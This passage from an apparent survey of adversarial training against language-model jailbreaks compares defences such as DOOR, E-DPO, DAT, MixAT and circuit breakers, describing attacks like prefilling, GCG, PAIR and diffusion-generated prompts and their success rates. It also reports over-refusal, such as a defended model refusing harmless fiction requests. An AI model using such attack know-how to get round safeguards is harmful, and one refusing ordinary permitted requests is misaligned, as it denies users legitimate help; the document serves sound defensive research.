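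The first term is the plain likelihood of a refusal given the first few tokens of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point $k$. This trains the model to stop and refuse after it has begun to comply, which ordinary refusal examples don't cover.

The second term, negative preference optimisation (NPO), suppresses the harmful answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the term's value falls from 2.77 to 0.38 when the answer becomes a hundred times rarer than in the reference model, and only from 0.38 to 0.04 with the next hundredfold cut. R2D2's $-\log(1-p)$ levels off in a similar way, but NPO measures the answer's probability relative to the reference model, so a long answer with a minute probability still produces a useful gradient. When Zhao and colleagues used $\log p$, which does not level off, the model's general abilities dropped substantially.

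The training set contained 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones. The original model generated the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to comply generated the harmful answers. The refusals therefore vary more than in CAT, which used a single sentence. A utility term on the harmless examples had four times the weight of the safety loss.

A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates on the tokens that matter most for refusing. The weight of refusal token $s_t$ is

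$$\left( \frac{p^*(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})} \right)^{1/\tau},$$

where $p^*$ comes from a safer model, in practice one trained with DPO, and $\tau$ is 5 in the main results. If the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the weight is $80^{0.2} = 2.4$. A token that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1. W-DOOR also applies NPO to each harmful token separately instead of to the whole answer, so its results reflect two changes.

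In the next table, "likelihood" means plain likelihood with harmful openings added to the prompts, in other words the first term of DOOR alone. Prefilling starts the model's answer with harmful text. The figures are percentages:

| Model and training | Prefilling ASR | GCG ASR | AutoDAN ASR | Multi-turn ASR | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
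| Likelihood | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 | 42.2 |
| Likelihood | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 43.8 |
| DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 34.7 | 44.0 |

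Plain likelihood training clearly defended better than DPO against prefilling on both models, and the two were about equal against GCG. DPO also reduced Gemma's general ability more. Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 53.6% to 47.8% after DPO and to 51.3% after likelihood training. Harmful openings in the prompts helped DPO too, but less than they helped plain likelihood.

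Most of DOOR's success against prefilling therefore comes from its first term, and from training on something very close to the attack. Adding NPO mainly helped against GCG, where ASR fell by a further five points on each model. Nearly all the methods made little difference to conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. On Llama, DOOR stopped three more of the 94 conversations than no training did. W-DOOR did better, especially on Gemma.

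None of these attacks is adaptive. Zhao and colleagues produced the GCG and AutoDAN prompts and the multi-turn conversations using the original models, then reused them on every trained version. A search against the DOOR model might well succeed more often. On the same tests, a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers did better than W-DOOR against GCG (4.5% attack success), AutoDAN (zero) and multi-turn conversations (21.3%), though its training data resembled HarmBench. Prefilling succeeded against the circuit-breaker model 33.8% of the time.

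The over-refusal figures may be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues describe their XSTest set as 350 harmless questions, but XSTest has 250 harmless questions and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the refusals may therefore be correct, which would explain why even the original models appear to refuse two questions in five. DOOR and W-DOOR also have identical figures on the two models, possibly because of a copying error. Zhao and colleagues think W-DOOR may increase over-refusal. Because the cut-off point is random, some of the "harmful" openings contain nothing harmful yet, and the model may learn to refuse after innocent text.

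### A safer reference model

DPO is a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward. *Mission Impossible* (2024) objects that on harmful requests the KL term keeps the model close to one that often complies. Its alternative, E-RLHF, adds a sentence to each harmful request that asks for an ethical response, and shows this version only to the reference model.

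The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request half the time and otherwise complies, a refusal earns one point more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The trained model will then comply 12% of the time. If an added sentence makes the reference model refuse 90% of the time, the trained model will comply only 1.5% of the time.

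In E-DPO, the DPO version, the reference probabilities are constants, so changing them only changes how strongly the trained model must favour refusal to reach a given loss. Here the added sentence raises the reference model's odds of refusing from 1 to 9, so the trained model's odds must be nine times as high to reach the same loss. CAPO has a similar effect when it gives the reference model a request without the attack.

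*Mission Impossible* motivates this with a theorem under the heading "Jailbreak is unavoidable". The theorem treats a response as one of $n$ possible explanations of a harmful concept, and counts a prompt as a jailbreak if expected harm reaches some threshold. It assumes that the model only produces meaningful explanations, and that an attacker can move the output probabilities a distance $\epsilon$ toward harm. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

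$$1 - \gamma_s\bigl(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\bigr).$$

$\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with $\epsilon$ and with the share of explanations that are harmful. $\gamma_s$ measures how heavily training has concentrated the model's outputs in the region that the attacker can't push into harm. If $\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is 0.99 and $\gamma_s$ is 10, the attacker succeeds at least 90% of the time. If $\gamma_s$ is 100, the bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any success. Safety training aims for a large $\gamma_s$, so the theorem doesn't show that jailbreaks are unavoidable in a well-defended model. It also assumes the attacker's power over the output, which a defence is meant to reduce.

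The experiments started from a public fine-tuned model and covered ten attacks plus the plain request. On HarmBench, the average attack success rate was 44.5% before preference training, 42.0% after DPO and 37.0% after E-DPO. On 100 requests from AdvBench, an older benchmark, the figures were 40.1%, 28.4% and 20.9%. Conversational quality hardly differed, at 6.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench for DPO and 6.6 for E-DPO.

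Changing the reference prompt takes almost no extra effort, so even this modest gain is worth having, but the method doesn't replace adversarial training. After E-DPO, the model still complied with 23.5% of HarmBench requests that had no attack applied. Adding the sentence to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe, so the method needs reliable labels for which prompts are harmful.

### How the loss affects later erosion

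A model can also lose its safety training when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tried five simple jailbreaks. Because the training tasks were ordinary, the results show how quickly safety erodes under each loss, not how well each loss works as a defence.

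The comparison covered six objectives. Three were plain likelihood, DPO, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which adds a preference term to plain likelihood. A fourth added a KL penalty. The last two changed the prompts. Conditional fine-tuning marks each prompt with a control token, and inoculation prompting explicitly requests bad behaviour in some prompts.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective makes little difference to robustness after short training but a large difference after long training, when models trained with plain likelihood or DPO become the most vulnerable and those trained with ORPO the least. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but the ORPO model solved 60.0% of problems correctly, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

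The evidence is weaker when results are averaged over all training lengths. On mathematics, ORPO had the lowest ASR at 6.8%, followed by plain likelihood at 8.5% and DPO at 9.1%. The KL penalty had the highest, at 11.5%, although the paper describes it as one of the safer objectives. On the other three subjects, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points, so they do not clearly differ.

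Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO resists erosion better than DPO because its likelihood term anchors the model to the preferred answer. This agrees with the gradient analysis of Zhao and colleagues, but the experiment tests the explanation only loosely. The DPO formula in the paper leaves out the reference model, and if the code does too, the DPO result applies to a different loss. The rejected answers also included unsafe responses, so DPO and ORPO trained on safety information that plain likelihood didn't have.

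### What a pair of answers leaves out

The reference model and the limited gap prevent endless suppression of the target, but they don't solve the problem in run B. In the CAPO example, the original model gave the refusal a probability of 0.60 and the target 0.01. A model that gives them 0.06 and 0.000135 has a gap of 2 and a loss of zero, but the loss doesn't constrain where the remaining 94% of its probability goes. Adding the plain likelihood of the refusal, as DOOR and ORPO do, restores the upper bound on expected harm for the training prompts.

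Like the away term, both kinds of loss evaluate only texts chosen in advance, so they can miss harmful answers that are worded differently. Larger and more varied sets of pairs reduce this problem. Sampling new answers from the model as it trains, and having a judge decide which to prefer, reduces it further because the rejected answers are then ones the current model actually gives.

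## Do defences overfit to the attacks they were trained on?

A model overfits when it does well on examples like those in its training set and much worse on others. In R2D2 and CAT, each harmful example consists of a request, an alteration that the attack step makes to it, and a target response. A defence can overfit to any of them:

| Overfitting to | What the model has learned | A test that would reveal it |
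|---|---|---|
| The target response | To avoid one opening, but not the same harmful advice in other words | Attack the same requests in the same way, but aim for another response or for expected harm |
| The type of perturbation | To resist shifted embeddings, say, but not rephrased requests | Keep the requests and the aim, but alter the prompts in another way |
| The training prompts | To refuse the requests and wordings in the training set, but not the same requests in the past tense or another language | Keep the attack and the aim, but use new requests or new wordings |

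Published tests rarely change only one ingredient, such as the perturbation or the target, at a time. PAIR, for example, rewrites the request and is guided by a judge instead of a target. If PAIR breaks a model trained with CAT, either difference could be the reason. Training two models that differ in one ingredient and attacking both in the same way is often clearer.

Attack success rose from 2% to 50% when an attack aimed to maximise expected harm, but this doesn't settle whether defences overfit to their training attacks either. The model in that test used circuit breakers, which don't train against a target-likelihood loss, so the result mainly shows the risk of testing with a single target.

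Over-refusal can also hide overfitting. Fu and Wang found that CAT cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral 7B from 56% to 12%, a much larger fall than Xhonneux and colleagues had seen. But the win rate of Fu and Wang's model on ordinary requests also collapsed, so the model may simply have become worse at answering anything.

### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues designed DAT to prevent overfitting to the training prompts. They start from the risk that a defender would ideally minimise:

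$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \tilde q}\left[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\right], \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $y$ is a harmful response, $x$ is a prompt and $\tilde q$ is the distribution of such pairs in natural language. The robust loss $\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the highest loss that a permitted perturbation $\delta$ can cause. Averaging over all of language is impossible, so training averages over a finite dataset.

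The robust loss measured on a training set can be wrong in two ways. If the search for $\delta$ stops too early, the measured loss on a training prompt is too low. If the dataset lacks some kind of prompt, the average is misleading even when the search is perfect. Suppose half of all harmful prompts are commands, with a robust loss of 0.2, and half are questions about the past, with a robust loss of 4. The true risk is 2.1, but a dataset containing only commands gives 0.2, however hard we search around each command.

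Hu and colleagues argue that earlier defences focused on the search and neglected the dataset. They distinguish model-specific prompts, which exploit one model's weights and rarely work on another, from data-specific prompts, which are likely to come before harmful text in most models' training data. They class most GCG prompts as model-specific. Translations and past-tense rewordings are ordinary language and are easily left out of a small training set.

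### Working backwards from the response

One way to sample from $\tilde q$ is to choose a harmful response and then draw a prompt that would plausibly lead to it. A diffusion language model can fill in the prompt for a fixed response because it learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. An ordinary language model isn't suited to this because it writes from left to right and only learns how likely a response is given a prompt.

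Hu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model called LLaDA to generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful request in HarmBench's training set. They tried the prompts on the model they were about to defend, scored its answers with a judge called StrongREJECT, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per request, or 1,600 in total. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_{\mathrm{harm}},\; x \sim p_{\mathrm{diff}}(x \mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\,\bigl(\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(s \mid x+\delta)\bigr)\right] + \lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

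where $D_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is the set of harmful responses, $p_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the diffusion model, $s$ is the refusal and $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. The terms inside the brackets are CAT's away and toward terms. DAT's main change is the source of $x$.

### Results on two models

The test used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. The direct attack samples 1,000 answers to the plain request. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions with random changes to the spelling and capitalisation. The diffusion attack uses prompts that a diffusion model has generated from harmful responses. LAT is the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues, and MixAT combines rephrased text with continuous attacks. The figures are ASR in percent, and the last column counts requests that at least one attack broke:

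| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Diffusion | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
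| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

The next table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered and its accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Model and defence | XSTest | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
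| Llama 3 8B, original | 66.0 | 63.8 | 81.5 | 53.0 |
| CAT | 46.4 | 63.7 | 81.0 | 52.0 |
| LAT | 44.4 | 61.9 | 78.4 | 48.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 67.2 | 63.6 | 81.5 | 53.3 |
| MixAT with GCG | 45.6 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 51.3 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 53.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 74.8 | 78.9 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| CAT | 54.4 | 78.7 | 85.6 | 60.7 |
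| MixAT with GCG | 38.8 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 |

(The circuit-breaker model had XSTest questions in its training data, so its score there means little.)

On Llama, CAT had seemed very robust until the diffusion attack succeeded on 88% of requests. At least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests to the DAT model, compared with 77% to 94% for the four earlier defences. Extra refusals don't explain DAT's advantage over CAT, since both models answered the same share of XSTest prompts.

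CAT and DAT also train against the same kind of target with the same loss, but changing the prompts cut the diffusion attack's success rate by 56 percentage points. The loss alone therefore doesn't explain CAT's failure, and prompt coverage matters too. How much the loss matters is still open, because Hu and colleagues didn't train a model on the diffusion prompts with a different loss.

The "diffusion prompts only" model was trained without an attack step. It did better than DAT against the diffusion attack, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 20%. CAT shows the opposite pattern. These results are fairly direct evidence that defences overfit to the type of perturbation they were trained on. DAT reduces this overfitting by training on both types.

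### How much depends on the diffusion attack?

DAT's training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the attack that determines the result of the comparison. The same judge selected those prompts and scored the test.

The table gives rough bounds on the results without the diffusion attack. On Llama, the other four attacks together must have broken between 13 and 17 of the 100 requests for CAT, between 8 and 18 for DAT, and between 4 and 10 for MixAT. The lower figures assume as much overlap as possible between the requests each attack broke, and the higher figures assume none. These ranges give no reason to prefer DAT to CAT. Against GCG alone, DAT did slightly worse, with 8% of requests broken compared with 4% for CAT.

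The corresponding ranges for Qwen are 14 to 34 for CAT, 5 to 8 for DAT and 5 to 7 for MixAT. DAT clearly beats CAT there on attacks that don't resemble its training prompts. But the DAT model trained with 40 attack steps per example and the CAT model with 20, and DAT answered fewer XSTest requests. The new prompts may not deserve all the credit. (Hu and colleagues state that they matched the optimiser settings of the models they trained, but their appendix lists different batch sizes for CAT and DAT on both models and different learning rates on Llama.)

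They also varied the number and quality of the prompts. With one diffusion prompt per request, the diffusion attack succeeded against Llama 54% of the time. With 16, it succeeded 22% of the time, and XSTest scores stayed at around 40%. The main table gives a 32% success rate for what should be the same 16-prompt model, but that model answered slightly more XSTest requests, so the gap may reflect a different balance between robustness and refusal.

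When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of 1,000 prompts instead of the most effective, the attack success rate was 61%. Training on a single effective prompt gave better protection than training on these 16. They conclude that the training prompts must actually elicit harm. But 61% is well below CAT's 88%, even though these prompts had failed as jailbreaks, so some of DAT's protection may come from exposure to the generator's writing style.

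Other evidence suggests that the generator's prompts aren't limited to one narrow style. Their average similarity to each other was 0.18, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and they were more varied than prompts from GCG or Best-of-N. Diffusion prompts made for Llama also transferred better to five other models. Hu and colleagues use translated and past-tense requests to introduce the problem but don't include either in their experiments, which would have been a more convincing test.

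### The bound behind DAT

The theory compares the true risk with $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$, the same average with prompts drawn from the diffusion model. If the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts for a given response differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\mathrm{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

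Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Both risks use the same distribution of harmful responses, so they differ only in the prompts. For any one response, moving probability $\varepsilon$ between prompts changes the average loss by at most $2M\varepsilon$, because at worst it replaces a loss of $-M$ with a loss of $M$. Averaging over the responses gives the result. If $M$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1.

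The method that Hu and colleagues tested doesn't meet these conditions. They removed CAT's cut-offs, so the away term can fall without limit. Keeping the cut-offs wouldn't have been enough, because they limit only how low the loss can go, and the toward term can rise without limit. In their proof, they suggest clipping the loss at both ends. Without clipping, $M$ could be very large, since the log probability of a long response is a sum over all its tokens. With $M$ at 1,000, even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows a gap of 20.

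Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, and measuring it would require knowing the true distribution of prompts. Training also keeps only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts, so it doesn't follow the distribution in the theorem.

Another problem is that Hu and colleagues limit the number of search steps but not the size of $\delta$. If the search could reach every $\delta$, then $x+\delta$ could be any sequence of embeddings of the same length, whatever the original prompt was. The robust loss would then depend on the prompt only through its length, and more varied prompts would hardly help. In practice they probably help because short searches from different prompts end in different places. New prompts may therefore improve the search as well as the coverage, so the two errors are harder to separate than the theory implies.

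Warden changes the training distribution without adding prompts, by giving more weight to the examples with the highest loss. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* reports that Warden cut CAPO's average ASR over four kinds of attack from 23% to 12% on Zephyr 7B and from 44% to 21% on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3 8B, one version of Warden cut CAT's average ASR from 6% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless requests.

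This kind of robustness is limited to the training set. Warden covers every reweighting of the examples within a certain KL divergence, and that divergence is infinite for any distribution that includes a prompt outside the set. Warden can therefore prepare a model for a different mixture of the same prompts, but not directly for a new kind of prompt.

### Mixing text and embedding attacks

The method proposed in *MIXAT* (2025) addresses overfitting to the type of perturbation. It rephrases a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs CAT's continuous attack on the embeddings of the new text. The set of permitted inputs is

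$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the rephrasings of $x$. Half of the training batches use rephrased requests and the other half use plain ones, with the continuous attack applied to both. A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between unperturbed rephrasings and continuous attacks on plain requests.

The next table gives ASR on 40 HarmBench requests, in percent. "Any" counts requests broken by at least one of seven tests, six of them jailbreak attacks and one the plain request. CAT here is a version that the MixAT team trained themselves:

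| Training | Zephyr 7B: PAIR | Zephyr 7B: GCG | Zephyr 7B: any | Llama 3 8B: any | Qwen2.5 14B: any | Qwen2.5 32B: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 85 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| CAT | 55 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| Rephrasings only | 15 | 55 | 77.5 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| DualAT | 15 | 10 | 22.5 | 37.5 | – | – |
| MixAT | 0 | 12.5 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 5 | – |

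On Zephyr, CAT protected well against GCG and poorly against PAIR, while training on rephrasings did the reverse. DualAT trains on both types of attack and kept most of both benefits, so much of the gain comes from including both. MixAT, which applies one attack on top of the other, let attacks succeed on three fewer requests than DualAT on Zephyr and five fewer on Llama. It also refused less, answering 74% of XSTest on Zephyr compared with 47% for DualAT.

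MixAT still increased refusals a great deal on the larger models. Qwen2.5 14B answered 99% of XSTest before training and 40% afterwards. (The original Llama 3 8B scored 98% in this comparison and only 66% in that of Hu and colleagues, so XSTest figures from different papers aren't comparable.)

Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training helped further, but raised Zephyr's training time on a single processor from about two hours to 16.

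MixAT also tests computing all the attacks once, against the original model, instead of updating them during training. The share of requests broken by at least one attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama. (The main table reports 15% rather than 12.5% for the ordinary Zephyr model, a difference of one request.) Repeating the inner step therefore matters even if the type of attack never changes.

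MixAT's low failure rates did not hold against a new type of attack. In its own evaluation, the Llama model trained with GCG prompts failed on 15% of requests, a worst case that covered only the seven tests used. When Hu and colleagues added the diffusion attack, the figure rose to 77%.

Even results for the same attack can vary widely between studies. PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests against a Llama 3 8B model trained with CAT in the MixAT comparison, but on only 13% in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The two groups applied CAT differently and tested different requests, so it is hard to tell how much of CAT's weakness against PAIR comes from the method itself.

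### Changing only the training attacks

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any known jailbreaks, and trained the defender on the rewrites that succeeded. They repeated the defender's training with prompts from PAIR instead, keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

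The measure of harm was the StrongREJECT score, which is zero for a refusal and rises to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Training on the learned rewrites reduced the average score across five attacks by 43%, compared with 29% for training on the PAIR prompts. The model trained on PAIR prompts improved a lot against PAIR but much less against three attacks that work differently. This is good evidence of overfitting to a type of attack, although the two sets of prompts may also have differed in variety.

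The defender trained on learned rewrites overfitted in another way. Many of those rewrites presented the request as fiction or role play, and the defender began refusing harmless requests that involved fiction too. It answered 96% of XSTest's questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of its harmless questions set in games or stories. Overfitting to an attack's surface features can therefore cause over-refusal, which a test of attack success would miss.

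Broader training helps against future attacks only if they resemble past ones. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) looked for such resemblances by building a dictionary of jailbreak tactics. They report that most new jailbreaks recombine familiar tactics, and that training on varied combinations protects well against unseen attacks. If so, a defender needs to cover a manageable number of tactics instead of every possible prompt.

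A defence does not always need to be trained on varied attacks. The method in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales a small number of attention heads, which pass information between tokens. It rejected 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when trained on these together with human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

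One possible explanation is that the original model already recognises most disguised requests as harmful, and rescaling a few heads makes it refuse them. Such a small change also limits how much the model can learn about the details of particular attacks. CAT and DAT adjust far more of the network, so they may depend more on the variety of their training data.

### Do short attacks protect against long ones?

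A defence could also overfit to the length of an attack. Many text attacks append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the request. Longer suffixes give an attacker more freedom but take more computation to find, so a defender would prefer to train on short ones.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, study this with a simplified model like the one that Fu and Wang later used, which has to learn a linear rule from $N$ solved examples. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and can shift each of their inputs by up to a fixed distance. If training uses suffixes of length $M_{\mathrm{train}}$ and the test uses length $M_{\mathrm{test}}$, the trained model's error is at most

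$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\, \frac{M_{\mathrm{test}}^2}{M_{\mathrm{train}}^4}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input.

The last fraction is the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\mathrm{test}}}/M_{\mathrm{train}}$, so it stays the same if the training length doubles when the attack length quadruples. For a test suffix of length 120, the fraction is 23 after training at length 5 and 0.09 after training at length 20. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on suffixes of length about $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

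The theorem holds only up to an unknown constant, so it doesn't imply that training on 20-token suffixes protects against 400-token ones. The proof also relies on much the same assumptions about training as Fu and Wang's proof, and it requires that suffixes be not much longer than the original prompt.

The factor $N^2$ weakens the conclusion further. Keeping the ratio constant stops the bound from growing with the length of the attack, but doesn't make it small. To cancel $N^2$ too, $M_{\mathrm{train}}$ would have to grow like $\sqrt{N M_{\mathrm{test}}}$. This is at least $M_{\mathrm{test}}$ whenever the test suffix is no longer than the original prompt, so the training suffixes could no longer be shorter than the test suffixes. The bound may well be loose, but it can't establish by itself that short training suffixes are enough.

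Fu and colleagues found that training on short GCG suffixes also helped models resist much longer ones. They trained Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, using a loss with toward and utility terms but no away term. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced ASR by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

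For GCG, the correlation between ASR and $\sqrt{M_{\mathrm{test}}}/M_{\mathrm{train}}$ was above 0.7 on all five models. This fits the theory but isn't evidence for the square root in particular. Longer attacks should succeed more often and longer training suffixes should help the defender, so many other ratios of the two lengths would also correlate with ASR.

The pattern was less consistent for suffix attacks that hadn't appeared in training. With GCQ, the correlation was 0.72 on Qwen and zero on Llama 3. After training, two other attacks mostly failed regardless of suffix length, which left little variation to explain.

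Training on longer suffixes gave no further protection against PAIR, an attack that adds no suffix. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% without adversarial training to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. On Qwen, it fell from 71% to 17% with 10-token suffixes and was 26% with 50-token suffixes.

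## Can training on internal activations replace a target sentence?

Most of the defences so far train on the probability of particular texts, so they can miss harmful answers that are worded differently. Another approach changes how the model represents harmful content internally. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. If the same dangerous advice produces similar activations in English and in Spanish, one change to those activations could disrupt both versions, even though they share no words.

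The methods in this family depend on fixed texts to very different degrees. (Each also has a term, left out of the table, that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.)

| Method | What the loss measures | What training perturbs | Texts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Activations on harmful text, before and after training | Nothing | Examples of harmful answers |
| Latent adversarial training, targeted | Probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer | Activations, to make the harmful answer likely | Both answers |
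| Latent adversarial training, untargeted | Probability of a refusal | Activations, to make the refusal unlikely | A refusal |
| Refusal-feature training | Probability of a refusal | Activations, by removing the signal that a request is harmful | A refusal |
| Triplet loss | Distances between activations on harmful and harmless text | Nothing, or activations in one version | Examples of harmful answers |
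| Activation consistency training | Activations on a jailbreak and on the plain request | The wording of the prompt | None |

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tune a model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to. If $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations on a text $x$ at certain layers, and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the two parts of the loss are

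$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_{\theta_0}(x_h), h_\theta(x_h))\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \bigl\|h_{\theta_0}(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r)\bigr\|_2,$$

where $x_h$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ is one on which the model should behave as before. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the original activations are just (3, 4). If training moves them to (4, 3), the rerouting loss is still 0.96. At (4, −3) the loss is zero, and turning the activations further does not lower it. The loss therefore has a floor, whereas CAT's away term had none until Xhonneux and colleagues added a cut-off.

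This method has no attack step and doesn't measure the probability of any text. It still needs harmful answers, but it uses them as examples of a kind of content rather than as sentences to suppress. Llama 3 would normally refuse the matching requests, so for that model Zou and colleagues deleted the requests and trained on the answers alone.

Rerouting resembles an away term without a toward term. It specifies a direction that the activations must leave but not where they should go, which leaves 4,095 other directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. In practice, the model often lapses into nonsense partway through a harmful answer. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because later layers might still recover the harmful content from the new activations. It therefore gives no upper bound on expected harm.

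The original results were very good. The table gives ASR in percent on HarmBench requests, with an average over nine attacks and the plain request:

| | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | R2D2 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
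| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against only two of the attacks, a multilingual one and GCG, which was used in its training. Circuit breakers barely affected conversational quality, but with them Llama 3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

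Circuit breakers are trained without attacks, so they can't overfit to a particular attack, but they can overfit to the kind of harm they are trained on. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model was most robust in its own category, and its robustness in the others depended on how similar they were to that category.

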